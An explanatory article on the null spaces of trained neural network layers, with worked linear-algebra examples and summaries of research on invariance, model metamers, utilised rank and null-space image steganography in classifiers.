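# Null spaces of trained neural networks and what they reveal about learned representations

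## What a null space is and where a trained network has one

The null space of a neural network layer is the set of directions in which the layer's input can change without changing its output. The term comes from linear algebra, where the null space (or kernel) of a matrix is the set of all vectors that the matrix maps to zero. It applies to neural networks because most layers begin by multiplying their input by a matrix of learned weights. Many of these matrices turn a long list of numbers into a shorter one, so they must map some different inputs to the same output.

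Most attempts to interpret trained networks start from the directions to which a network responds. A smaller line of research studies what its layers ignore. *Make it SING* (Yadid, Levi and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical reason for doing so. An image classifier should ignore things that have no bearing on the label, such as the background or the lighting. If it also ignores things that do bear on the label, that may be a defect, and users cannot easily tell whether a model does this without rigorous testing. Anyone who has the weights can compute a layer's null space without any input data, but working out what its directions mean is much harder.

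### Layers as matrices

At each point in its processing, a network represents the input image or text as a list of numbers called the activation vector. A typical layer takes this vector x and computes f(Wx + b), where W is the matrix of weights, b is a fixed offset called the bias, and f is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. If W has m rows and n columns, it turns n numbers into m. Each row holds the weights for one number in Wx, which is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight.

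If a vector v is at right angles to every row of W, each of those sums is zero, so Wv = 0 and v belongs to the null space. Because W is linear, W(x + v) = Wx + Wv = Wx for every x, and adding any multiple of v, however large, also leaves Wx unchanged. The bias and the nonlinear function are applied only after W, so they cannot restore a difference that W has removed.

The row space of W is the set of all vectors formed by adding multiples of its rows. It is the orthogonal complement of the null space, meaning that every vector in one is at right angles to every vector in the other, and together they span the input space. The row space has dimension equal to the rank of W, and the null space has dimension n minus the rank. Any activation vector therefore splits in exactly one way into a row-space component, which determines the output, and a null-space component, which has no effect on it.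 Pattichis and Pattichis (2024), in *Understanding Neural Network Systems for Image Analysis Using Vector Spaces*, call the two spaces "signal" and "rejected signal". These names reflect only what affects the matrix's output. The rejected part may still be what a person would care about, which is why Pattichis and Pattichis recommend inspecting it.

### A worked example

The last linear layer of a classifier, the classifier head, turns a vector of features into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits. Suppose that a head takes three features and scores two classes:

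```
W = | 1  0  1 |
    | 0  1  1 |
```

The first logit is the sum of the first and third features, and the second logit is the sum of the second and third. Raising the first two features by 1 and lowering the third by 1 leaves both sums unchanged, so (1, 1, −1) is a null direction. The matrix's two rows are independent, so its rank is 2 and its null space has 3 − 2 = 1 dimension, which means every null direction is a multiple of this one.

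The feature (2, 1, 0) has logits (2, 1). Orthogonal projection onto the null direction (1, 1, −1) gives its null component. The dot product of the feature with the null direction is 3, and the squared length of the null direction is also 3. Their ratio is 1, so the null component is one times the null direction, or (1, 1, −1). Subtracting it, an operation called null removal, leaves (1, 0, 1). This new feature differs from the original in every entry, but the head gives it the same logits, (2, 1).

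The feature's squared length, 5, is the sum of the squared lengths of its row-space part, 2, and its null component, 3. By this measure, the head discards 60 per cent of the feature. Pattichis and Pattichis use the same ratio to measure how much of an image's "energy" a set of weights removes.

Nobody can find the null directions of a real head by inspection, and the standard tool for the job is the singular value decomposition (SVD). It writes W as UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are input directions at right angles to one another, and the columns of U are output directions at right angles to one another. The diagonal of Σ holds the singular values, which give the gain from each input direction to its partner on the output side. For the example the SVD gives:

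| Input direction | Gain | Output direction |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 2)/√6 | √3 ≈ 1.73 | (1, 1)/√2 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | 1 | (1, −1)/√2 |
| (1, 1, −1)/√3 | 0 | none |

The input directions with nonzero gain span the row space, and those with zero gain span the null space. Yadid and colleagues gather the null directions of a head into a matrix Vₙ and form the projector Πₙ = VₙVₙᵀ. Null removal turns a feature f into f − Πₙf, which performs the subtraction above for all the null directions at once. Some directions have singular values that are tiny but not zero, and researchers call their span an effective null space.

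A classifier usually converts its logits to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels. In the example, logits of (2, 1) give probabilities of about 73 and 27 per cent. Adding (1, 1, 2) to the feature moves it along the direction of highest gain, where the logits are most sensitive. This raises the logits to (5, 4), but the probabilities stay the same. A claim that a classifier ignores something therefore has to specify which output is meant. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) use this property of softmax to search language models for neurons whose effect on the logits is nearly uniform, since such neurons can have little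 direct influence on the predicted probabilities.

### Null spaces that the shape of a matrix forces

The rank of a matrix cannot exceed its number of rows, so a weight matrix with n columns and m rows, where m is smaller than n, has a null space of at least n − m dimensions, however it is trained.

The first layer of an image classifier often has the largest null space. In *Null Space Properties of Neural Networks with Applications to Image Steganography*, Li and Short (2024) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. Each 28 by 28 pixel image enters as 784 numbers, which the first layer reduces to 32. That layer's null space has 752 dimensions, 96 per cent of the input space. Every later layer works from those 32 numbers, so changing an image along the 752 dimensions doesn't affect the network's output.

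A convolutional first layer, which slides a small grid of weights (a kernel) across the image, discards much less. A single 3 by 3 kernel with no padding at the image's edges turns a 28 by 28 image into 26 by 26 outputs, which usually leaves 784 − 676 = 108 null dimensions. With enough padding to keep the output as large as the input, a kernel usually has no null space. When a layer has several kernels, its null space contains only the directions that are in every kernel's null space, and Li and Short think a layer with six kernels is unlikely to have any.

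They also observe that the architecture usually determines the dimension of the null space. Training determines its orientation within the input space. A digit network with random weights would also have 752 null dimensions, so that number is not evidence of what the trained network learned. Any such evidence has to come from which image patterns fall inside the null space.

The same caution applies to classifier heads. ResNet50, a widely used convolutional classifier, computes 2,048 features and uses them to score the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Its head therefore has at least 1,048 null dimensions, more than half of the feature space. *Make it SING* (Yadid et al., 2026) compares ResNet50 with DinoViT, a transformer image classifier. The code in the paper's supplement gives DinoViT 1,024 features, so with 1,000 classes its head must have at least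 24 null dimensions. The difference between these minimums comes from the shapes of the heads and exists before training.

The supplement also checks the algebra on trained heads by comparing three changes to a feature, all of the same length: one in the null space, one in a random direction, and one in a direction to which the logits respond strongly. The null-space change barely moved the logits, while the other two shifted them noticeably. The first result follows from the algebra, but the comparison shows that changes of this length are large enough to affect the logits when made in other directions.

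Nearly all language models are transformers, and the usual terms for their parts follow *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. Attention layers move information between tokens. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. A head's query and key matrices determine how much weight each earlier token receives, its value matrix extracts information from those tokens' residual streams, and its output matrix writes the weighted mix into the current token's stream. An MLP block handles one token at a time. It expands the residual vector into a longer list of hidden values, applies a nonlinear function to each, and compresses the list with a matrix called the down-projection. Every layer adds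 its result to the stream, so information stays there until a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. At the end, the unembedding matrix turns the stream into one logit for each item in the vocabulary.

A normalisation step comes before each of these reads. The common version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Subtracting the mean erases the direction in which all entries change by the same amount, and no layer that reads the result can recover it. The divisor depends on the length of the remaining vector, so a component that the next matrix maps to zero can still alter the output by rescaling the other components.

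The shapes below are for a model with residual vectors of 768 numbers, twelve attention heads per layer and MLP blocks four times as wide as the residual stream. It uses the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

| Matrix | Numbers in | Numbers out | Null dimensions that the shape forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP down-projection | 3,072 | 768 | 2,304 |
| Value matrix of one attention head | 768 | 64 | 704 |
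| Value matrices of all twelve heads together | 768 | 768 | 0 |
| MLP input matrix | 768 | 3,072 | 0 |
| Unembedding matrix | 768 | 50,257 | 0 |

The null space of the down-projection makes up three quarters of the hidden dimensions in such an MLP block. The hidden values affect the rest of the model only through this projection. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a change confined to the null space therefore leaves the block's output and the model's predictions unchanged. The paper calls a direction causally disconnected if activations vary along it but no later part of the network uses it.

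A direction in the null space of one attention head's value matrix may still affect the network's output, because other components also read the residual stream. That null space covers at least 704 of the stream's 768 dimensions, yet the twelve heads together may read all 768, and so may the MLP block and every later layer. *GRRR* (2026), a study of how post-training changes the weight matrices of language models, treats a layer's null space as a local property because other layers may already process the features that this layer discards. A description of a direction in the residual stream as null therefore has to specify which component maps it to zero.

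*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies the SVD to the product of an attention head's value and output matrices in CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a common space. Each singular value is the gain between a direction that the head reads from the residual stream and a direction that it writes to.

### Null spaces that training produces

A matrix with at least as many rows as columns does not have to map any nonzero input to zero, and one with random weights almost certainly does not. If a trained matrix of that shape has a null space, training is the likely explanation. For example, Stolfo and colleagues found that GPT-2's unembedding matrix maps about a dozen of its 768 input directions almost to zero, even though it has 50,257 outputs.

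Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026), in *Which the Eye Fears*, report a pattern that involves more of the network. They studied massive activations, a handful of coordinates in the residual stream whose values exceed the others by orders of magnitude and stay huge through nearly all layers. They wanted to explain why no later layer subtracts these values, though any could in principle. They distinguish a matrix's input null space, the directions it does not read, from its output null space, the directions it cannot write. In three Llama models and one Qwen3 model, with 135 million to 2.56 billion parameters, the value, query and MLP input matrices responded unusually weakly to the massive coordinates. The matrices that write to the stream showed no such restriction, and the layers kept adding to those coordinates.

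Their term for this is "read-blindness", though the measured effect is weaker than the term suggests. The score is 1/(1 + r), where r is the matrix's squared response to one coordinate divided by its average squared response over all coordinates. A coordinate with an average squared response scores 0.5, and one that produces no response scores 1. In the value matrices, the median massive coordinate scored between 0.70 and 0.78 across the four models, even using each coordinate's highest score from any layer. A score of 0.75 means the squared response is a third of the average, so the matrix still responds weakly to the coordinate. The consistency of the effect is more impressive than its size, since almost every massive coordinate in the value and MLP input matrices scored higher than almost every non-massive one.

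There is good evidence that training produces the pattern. In the 1.28-billion-parameter Llama model, the MLP input matrices began to single out the coordinates that would later become massive after about 2,300 of 20,000 training steps. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then trained the same model again while keeping its combined value matrix orthogonal, which rules out any null space there. Perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, barely changed, going from 14.21 to 14.24. The massive activations survived, and the query and MLP input matrices still responded weakly to them. When they instead froze the MLP input matrices in an orthogonal form, the largest activation fell from about 2,270 to 681, but the attention layers still responded weakly to the massive activations. The value matrix's very weak response in the original model seems to be one of several arrangements that would have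 worked about equally well.

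## Exact, approximate, local and unused directions

Researchers use the term "null space" for at least five different things, and a finding about one of them often does not carry over to the others. A small network helps to tell them apart. It multiplies three input numbers by the matrix W from the worked example, applies ReLU (which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero), and adds the two results:

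```
f(x) = ReLU(x1 + x3) + ReLU(x2 + x3)
```

| Notion | Condition on a direction v | What it depends on | Example in the small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact null space of W | Wv = 0 | One weight matrix | (1, 1, −1) |
| Effective null space of W | Wv is small relative to v | One weight matrix and a cutoff | (1, −1, 0), if a gain of 1 counts as small |
| Null space of the network | f(x + av) = f(x) for every input x and every number a | All the weights | (1, 1, −1) |
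| Local null space at x | J(x)v = 0, where J(x) holds the slopes of f at x | All the weights and one input | (0, 1, 0) at the input (2, −3, 0) |
| Unused directions | The data hardly vary along v | The activations | (0, 0, 1), if x3 is zero in all the data |

### The null space of a whole network

For a matrix, the vectors that map to zero are exactly those that leave the output unchanged when added to any input. In a nonlinear network, these two sets can differ. The small network maps (−1, 0, 0) to zero, but adding that vector to the input (2, 1, 0) lowers the output from 3 to 2. Li and Short use the second property to define the null space N(f) of a nonlinear map f as the set of all vectors v for which f(x + av) = f(x), for every input x and every number a. They prove that this set is a subspace, as it is for a matrix. Its members all map to f(0), which need not be zero.

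The condition on a prevents v from counting as null merely because it is a period of the function. For example, adding 2π to x never changes sin x, but adding π usually does. If the definition required invariance at only one scale of v, 2π would count as null even though almost every small change in x changes sin x.

Nobody can check the definition directly, since that would mean trying every input at every scale. Li and Short instead use what they call a partial null space. Suppose that f applies a linear map f₁ and then any function f₂. The null space of f₁ is a partial null space of f, and it always lies inside N(f), because adding one of its vectors to x does not change the input to f₂. A fully connected network first multiplies its input by a weight matrix W₁, and the rest of the network can count as f₂. The null space of W₁ therefore lies inside the network's null space, whatever the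 later layers do.

They also prove that some choice of f₁ yields the whole of N(f). Let f₁ be a linear map that sends two inputs to the same point exactly when they differ by a vector in N(f). Since f gives the same output for any two such inputs, it can be computed from the output of f₁. N(f) is therefore the largest partial null space.

The network's null space, N(f), can be larger than the first layer's. If the small network gave its second hidden unit a weight of zero in the final sum, the output would depend only on x1 + x3, and N(f) would have two dimensions instead of one, even though W had not changed. Li and Short therefore claim only that the two null spaces are equal "in most cases". Their image experiments, described in the next section, need only the first layer's null space, which N(f) always contains.

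### Directions that are null at one input

The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of a network's outputs at the input x. Its kernel, the local null space, contains the directions in which a very small step has no first-order effect. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit is either on or off at a given input, and the Jacobian is the product of the weight matrices with the rows of the inactive units set to zero. The small network has four cases:

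| Units that are on | Jacobian | Directions that span the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Both | (1, 1, 2) | (1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 0) |
| First only | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 1, −1) and (0, 1, 0) |
| Second only | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 1, −1) and (1, 0, 0) |
| Neither | (0, 0, 0) | All three axes |

Only multiples of (1, 1, −1) lie in all four kernels, so N(f) has one dimension. The direction (0, 1, 0) is null at the input (2, −3, 0), where the second unit is off and the output is 2. Raising x2 by 1 leaves the output at 2, but raising it by 4 switches the second unit on and the output becomes 3. At the input (2, 1, 0), where both units are on, even a small change in x2 changes the output.

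The direction (1, −1, 0) is locally null for a different reason. When both units are on, a step along it raises one hidden value and lowers the other by the same amount, and the two changes cancel when the second layer sums them. The direction is therefore not in the null space of W.

Local null spaces are larger than exact ones in real networks too. The digit classifier that Li and Short trained has 752 exact null dimensions in its first layer. Its Jacobian has only ten rows, one for each output, so the local null space at every image covers at least 774 of the 784 input dimensions. The additional directions can differ from one image to the next, and the output stays nearly constant along them only for small steps, so a list of them for one image does not describe what the network ignores in general.

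### Why a small singular value is not enough

The singular values of a trained matrix are rarely exactly zero, so defining an effective null space requires a cutoff. In *Revealing the Utilized Rank of Subspaces of Learning in Neural Networks*, Garg, Koguchi and colleagues (2024) count the fewest singular values needed to cover 99.99 per cent of the sum of squares, and ignore the rest as possible numerical error. By this rule, which considers only the weights, the average layer of ViT-B/16, a transformer image classifier, has 94 per cent of the highest rank its shape allows, leaving very few spare directions.

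A cutoff on singular values is based only on each direction's gain, but a direction's effect on a layer's output is that gain multiplied by the activation's component along it. A gain of 0.01 applied to a component of 500 contributes 5 to the output, whereas a gain of 1 applied to a component of 1 contributes only 1. This matters for the massive activations that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues studied, because the matrices respond weakly to the coordinates with the largest values. Conversely, a direction with a high gain contributes nothing if no activation has a component along it.

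### Directions that the data leave unused

Garg and colleagues define a measure called the utilised rank, which depends on the data as well as the weights. They run images through the network and collect each layer's inputs X and outputs Y. An SVD of X gives the input directions that account for most of its squared length, and an SVD of Y does the same for the outputs. They then replace the weight matrix W with P_T W P_S, where P_S projects onto the kept input directions and P_T onto the kept output directions. The utilised rank is the number of kept input directions or kept output directions, whichever is smaller.

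If the projections keep a fraction e_S of the input's squared length ‖X‖² and e_T of the output's ‖Y‖², the squared error in the layer's output is at most (1 − e_T)‖Y‖² + (1 − e_S)‖X‖²‖W‖². The first term is the discarded output. The second is the discarded input multiplied by the squared norm of the weights, since the layer may well respond to what the projection removed. The bound does not show how much error the network can tolerate, so Garg and colleagues search for the smallest subspaces that keep the loss of validation accuracy within a tolerance, usually 0.1 percentage points for each projection.

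By this measure, ViT-B/16 uses 35 per cent of its available rank on ImageNet, and the larger ViT-L/16 uses 20 per cent. These figures depend heavily on the tolerance, as the results for ViT-B/16 show:

| Tolerance per projection (percentage points) | Average share of rank used | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 57.9% | 81.2% |
| 0.05 | 38.7% | 80.8% |
| 0.1 | 34.6% | 80.7% |
| 0.5 | 22.5% | 79.9% |

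The losses are small compared with the original network's accuracy of 80.9 per cent, but these accuracies were measured after further training. With two projections in each of about 50 layers, a tolerance of 0.1 points per projection permits a loss of roughly 10 points before that training begins. Some of the discarded directions probably contributed to accuracy, and the smaller network then learned to compensate for their removal.

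The data occupy some of the discarded directions. In one layer of VGG11, an older convolutional classifier, about 200 of 1,024 input directions were enough for full accuracy, although they held only 80 per cent of the inputs' squared length. The other 20 per cent made no difference to accuracy. Utilised rank therefore does not distinguish directions that the data leave unused from directions that the data occupy but the network can do without.

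Still, this measure captures something that the weights alone do not. VGG19 used 32 per cent of its rank when trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 51 per cent on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. ViT-B/16 used 69 per cent when Garg and colleagues took a version pretrained with loose labels and trained only a new head for ImageNet, but 57 per cent when they used a version with all its layers fine-tuned on ImageNet. A network trained for one task seems to need fewer directions than one that has learned features for many.

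A layer may respond strongly to an unused direction, so an unused direction need not be null. If x3 is zero in all the data, the small network never receives an input with a component along (0, 0, 1), but raising x3 by 1 would still raise the output by 2 when both hidden units are on. Such directions, called dormant in a later section, differ from causally disconnected ones, along which activations vary without affecting any later part of the network. AlphaEdit, a method for changing individual facts in a language model, restricts each change in a weight matrix to input directions along which the activations for other facts have almost no component, so the matrix's output for those facts stays almost the same.

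### What networks ignore outside their null spaces

Two inputs can have the same output even though the difference between them is not a null direction. The small network returns 3 for both (2, 1, 0) and (3, −5, 0), but 2.5 at their midpoint. The set of all inputs that share an output is called a pre-image. In a nonlinear network this set usually bends, and N(f) contains only the directions in which one can move in a straight line from every input without changing the output.

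In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an image classifier from invertible layers, so it converts an image into an equally long list of numbers without losing information. The classifier uses some of these numbers as logits, one per class, and ignores the rest. The ignored part is a linear null space of this last step. The images that share the same logits form a complicated curved set, but one can still sample from it exactly. Jacobsen and colleagues combined the logits from one image with the ignored numbers from another, then ran the network backwards to get a new image.

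The new images looked like the images that supplied the ignored numbers, but all 1,000 of their ImageNet logits matched those of the other image. The method could combine almost any visible content with almost any set of logits. The classifier was competitive with ordinary networks of the time, with an ImageNet error rate of 29.5 per cent, compared with 28.7 for VGG19 and 30.4 for ResNet18. The invertible design was not the cause, because a gradient search produced similar images for a standard ResNet152, with approximately matching logits.

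The ignored numbers also contained a second copy of the information that the classifier was supposed to find. On handwritten digits, a new classifier trained only on the ignored numbers had a test error of 0.34 per cent, against 0.39 per cent for the logits. The difference is five images in 10,000, which is too few to show that the ignored numbers were better, but they were about as good.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training objective, cross-entropy, which trains the logits to predict the label. Once one set of features predicts it well, using others does little to reduce the loss. They tested this by adding a single pixel to each training digit, in a position that indicated the label, and leaving it out at test time. A ResNet made no errors on the training images but misclassified 73.8 per cent of the test images. The invertible network misclassified 57.1 per cent.

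They then added a penalty that applied whenever a second classifier could read the label from the ignored numbers. This reduced the invertible network's error on the altered test to 34.7 per cent. On ordinary digits, it raised the error of a classifier trained on the ignored numbers from 0.34 to 27.7 per cent, with no loss of accuracy in the logits. The ignored numbers evidently still contained quite a lot of label information, since guessing among ten digits gives an error of about 90 per cent, but Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that they removed most of it.

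Even an exact null direction can matter for the task. Another example from the same paper is a classifier that must tell whether a point is on an inner or an outer sphere. If it leaves out one coordinate when computing the distance from the centre, it can still reach perfect accuracy on the test data. The missing coordinate is then in N(f), and changing it can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction.

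In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) measured how far such invariances differ from those of people. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations as a natural image or sound at a chosen stage of a network. To make one, they started from random noise and adjusted it with 24,000 steps of gradient descent to match the natural input's activations. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched far more closely than those of random pairs of natural inputs, and the network gave it the same class as the original.

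The visual experiments used 400 photographs from 16 categories. In the first experiment, 22 participants sorted metamers from five standard networks, along with photographs, into the 16 categories. They could usually recognise metamers from early stages. For metamers from the latest stages, their accuracy fell almost to chance (about 6 per cent), although the networks classified these metamers as reliably as the photographs. Results were similar for five networks trained on larger datasets, networks trained without labels, and two networks for speech.

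Most of these images look like noise, perhaps because the search began with noise. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not sample a network's metamers evenly, so the experiments cannot show what share of them people would fail to recognise. But two other results suggest that the finding is not just a product of the search. Adding a smoothness penalty to the search made the images somewhat easier for people to recognise, but changing how the network was trained helped more. Other networks also did badly at recognising the late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet50. If recognising objects required these invariances, other networks trained on the same task should share them, but the invariances seem to be peculiar to each network.

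The training change that helped was adversarial training, in which the network learns to classify images correctly despite small alterations designed to mislead it. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) seems to conflict with this. It reports that classifiers trained to resist small alterations were more vulnerable to changes that alter an image's true class but not the prediction. The two results are compatible because the tests differ. Its attacks stayed close to a real image and made changes that a network should have noticed, whereas Feather and colleagues started from noise and did not limit where the search could go. Training a network to ignore small changes can make it miss those that alter the true class, even if its invariances over longer distances become more like those of people.

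### Similar terms for other things

Work on language models uses some of the same vocabulary for directions that are not null. In *Invariant Features in Language Models*, Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) looked for directions that separate a sentence's meaning from its wording. They wrote 1,400 groups of sentences, each with an original sentence, 20 paraphrases and 20 sentences with a different meaning, and ran them through nine models with 4 to 16 billion parameters. From the activations at the last token they computed two covariance matrices, S_sp for changes due to paraphrasing and S_sc for changes that came with a new meaning, and then solved S_sc v = λ S_sp v. Activations vary much more with meaning than with wording along a direction with a large λ, which they call "invariant". They call everything at right angles to the chosen invariant directions the "nuisance" part.

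Replacing the invariant part of one sentence's activation with the same part from a paraphrase hardly changed the model's next-word probabilities. The average divergence was between 0.03 and 0.05 in all nine models. It was between 0.34 and 0.43 when the replacement came from a sentence in the same group with a different meaning, and about 0.98 when it came from another group. The low figure for paraphrases is partly a result of the method, which selects directions along which paraphrases barely differ, so swapping their values can have little effect.

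The same experiment on the nuisance part is more relevant to null spaces. Dasgupta and colleagues found that exchanging this part between paraphrases shifted the output noticeably, so the output depends on these directions. The shifts grew in later layers and were about as large for paraphrases as for changes of meaning, which suggests that the nuisance part probably still contains some of the meaning. The split also differs from one group of sentences to the next, whereas an exact null space is a fixed property of the weights.

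The "sparse null code" is even further from a null space, despite its name. Robinson, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) examined three vision transformers and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, in *A sparse null code emerges in deep neural networks*. From the middle layers onwards, many patches of background or plain texture had almost the same activation vector, with a few very large values and the rest close to zero. In a transformer trained to match images with captions, the sparsest vectors from 500 images had an average correlation of 0.996. The researchers interpret the pattern as a marker for parts of the image that do not help to identify the object.

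This pattern is one of the strongest signals in the network. It lies close to the first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most, and later weights are tuned to it. In the transformers it can also act through LayerNorm, where its few large values increase the divisor and shrink everything else at that patch. Robinson and colleagues show this shrinking in an example but do not test how removing the pattern changes the predictions, so its use as a mask remains a plausible guess. If they are right, "null" describes the image region that the pattern marks, and the network relies on the pattern to ignore that region.

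## What the first layer discards from an image

Each number in the input to an image classifier's first layer is the brightness of a pixel, or of one colour in a pixel. A null direction of this layer is therefore an image, and so is the null component of any photograph. People can look at both, whereas the inputs to later layers have no obvious appearance.

### Splitting an image in two

Pattichis and Pattichis begin with a single neuron whose weight vector is w. The part of an image x that the neuron reads is some multiple of w, say p = cw, and the residual x − p must be at right angles to w. Setting w·(x − cw) = 0 gives c = (w·x)/‖w‖², so

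```
p = ((w·x)/‖w‖²) w        residual = x − p
```

The formula printed in their paper ends in x instead of w, which would make p a scaled copy of the whole image.

Suppose an image has two pixels, x = (3, 1), and the neuron adds them, so w = (1, 1). The projection of x onto w is p = (2, 2), and the residual is (1, −1). The neuron responds to the total brightness and discards the difference between the pixels. The residual's squared length is 2 and the image's is 10, so the neuron discards 20 per cent of the image's energy. This percentage depends on how the pixels are coded. Subtracting 2 from both pixels doesn't change the difference between them, but the image becomes (1, −1) and the neuron now discards all of its energy.

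Pattichis and Pattichis applied the method to a single-layer network that turns the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit into ten scores. It correctly classified 92 per cent of digits on MNIST, the standard collection of such images. They displayed the ten directions of its row space as pictures, each scaled by its singular value. The condition number, which is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, was 7.22. The direction with the smallest singular value looked mostly like noise.

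They also averaged the images of each digit and displayed the residuals. The residual for 8 contained a dark eight, and the one for 0 was similar, which suggested to them that the weights had extracted the shape. The other residuals still contained strong traces of the digit. They attribute these traces to shifts in position, which the network cannot allow for and the average image blurs together.

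These pictures are hard to interpret without a baseline. On average, a randomly oriented subspace with k of the 784 dimensions contains k/784 of an image's energy. One neuron with random weights would leave about 99.9 per cent of the energy in the residual, and ten would leave 98.7 per cent. Any network of this shape is likely to leave a visible digit in the residual, so a strong residual is not evidence that the network missed something. The dark eight is also ambiguous, because it still looks like an eight.

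### Hiding one image inside another

Li and Short used the 752 null dimensions of their digit classifier to hide one image inside another, a practice known as steganography. The classifier has layers of 784, 32, 16 and 10 numbers. In one example they hid a 2 inside a picture of a 7:

1. They computed the SVD of the first weight matrix, W₁, and kept the input directions with zero gain.
2. They projected the 7, the cover image C, onto those directions to get its null component Ĉ.
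3. They removed the null component of the 2, the hidden image H, which left its row-space part H⊥.
4. They added the two parts as S = 0.2H⊥ + 0.51Ĉ, choosing weights that kept every pixel within the permitted range of −1 to 1.

The result looks like a 7 with some noise, but the network classified it as a 2 with 99.9 per cent confidence. The first layer computes

```
W₁S = 0.2 W₁H⊥ + 0.51 W₁Ĉ = 0.2 W₁H
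```

The cover image's term is zero, and H⊥ gives the same product as H, so every later layer receives the same input it would get from a faint copy of the 2.

The sizes of the two spaces help to explain why the final picture looks like the cover. A randomly oriented null space would contain about 96 per cent of an average image's energy. For two images of equal energy, the weights above would then give the cover about 150 times as much energy in the final picture as the hidden digit. Training may have turned the row space towards the digits, so the real ratio could be lower.

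The method depends on the network recognising faint images. Dimming an image can change how a network classifies it, so Li and Short trained theirs on both the original digits and copies dimmed to 0.2 of their strength. The network classified 99.79 per cent of the original training images correctly and 99.78 per cent of the faint ones. They then kept 50,000 images that it classified correctly at both strengths. For any pair of these, the algebra guarantees that the network will recognise the hidden digit. Li and Short offer example pictures as evidence that people will see only the cover, but they did not test this on viewers.

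In an example from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the network classified a faint shirt hidden in a picture of trousers as a shirt with 86.4 per cent confidence. It gave the same confidence to the faint shirt on its own, with another 13.4 per cent on "T-shirt/Top", so the trousers had no effect, as the algebra predicts. Confidence was lower because dimming the shirt had obscured its collar and buttons. Li and Short show example pictures for EMNIST, which adds handwritten letters, and CIFAR-10, but give no accuracy or confidence figures for either.

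Adding misleading images to the training data with the correct labels, the usual defence, does not work here. The combined image and the faint 2 are identical after the first layer, so no change to the later weights can separate them. Changing W₁ can change the directions in its null space, but the null space will still have at least 752 dimensions, and an attacker who has the new weights can repeat the attack. Li and Short therefore attribute the weakness to the architecture.

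### Why convolutions discard less

A 3 by 3 kernel without padding has a 108-dimensional null space on 28 by 28 images, and every image in it can be constructed directly. The top two rows and the left two columns, which together contain 108 pixels, can take any values. Requiring the first output to be zero then determines the bottom-right pixel of the first 3 by 3 window, provided that the kernel's weight for that pixel is not zero. Moving the window one step at a time determines the remaining pixels in the same way.

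Li and Short are right that six such kernels are unlikely to share any null directions, but the null spaces of kernels overlap more readily than arbitrary subspaces of the same size do. Any kernel turns a pattern whose brightness at row i and column j is aⁱbʲ into a multiple of itself. The multiplier is a polynomial in a and b whose coefficients are the kernel's weights, and the pattern is null when that polynomial equals zero. Two 3 by 3 kernels give two equations in two unknowns, which generally have eight solutions (some of them complex), so the kernels usually share eight null dimensions. A third kernel adds a third equation, which usually leaves no solution.

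One exception could easily occur in practice. A uniform image has a = b = 1, so its multiplier is the sum of the kernel's weights. If every kernel's weights sum to zero, as in simple edge detectors, a layer without padding discards overall brightness no matter how many kernels it has.

Pattichis and Pattichis examined the 4,096 kernels of an early layer in ResNet18 after training on MNIST. They treated each kernel as a row of nine numbers in a matrix and found that the matrix had a condition number of 1.07, so the kernels together respond almost equally to every direction in a 3 by 3 patch. With 4,096 random kernels, the condition number would be about 1.1, so this result does not show that training preserved all nine directions.

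Even when a convolution has no null space, the ReLU that follows it can lose information. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2020) gives a sufficient condition on the kernels for a convolutional layer with ReLU to map different images to different outputs.

### Patch embeddings in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches that do not overlap and multiplies each patch by the same matrix, the patch embedding. A colour patch of r by r pixels has 3r² numbers. If the embedding has fewer, a null space is unavoidable. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers*, measured it in eight pretrained models:

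| Model | Patch size in pixels | Numbers per patch | Embedding size | Null dimensions per patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-tiny | 16 × 16 | 768 | 192 | 576 |
| ViT-small | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 384 | 2,688 |
| ViT-small | 16 × 16 | 768 | 384 | 384 |
| ViT-base | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 768 | 2,304 |
| ViT-base | 16 × 16 | 768 | 768 | 2 |
| ViT-base | 8 × 8 | 192 | 768 | 0 |
| ViT-large | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
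| ViT-large | 16 × 16 | 768 | 1,024 | 0 |

Since the patches do not overlap, each one adds its own null dimensions. In a 224 by 224 image, ViT-base with 32-pixel patches discards 112,896 of 150,528 dimensions, or 75 per cent. Liu and colleagues added noise from these dimensions to a photograph, which changed the picture visibly but left the model's predictions identical.

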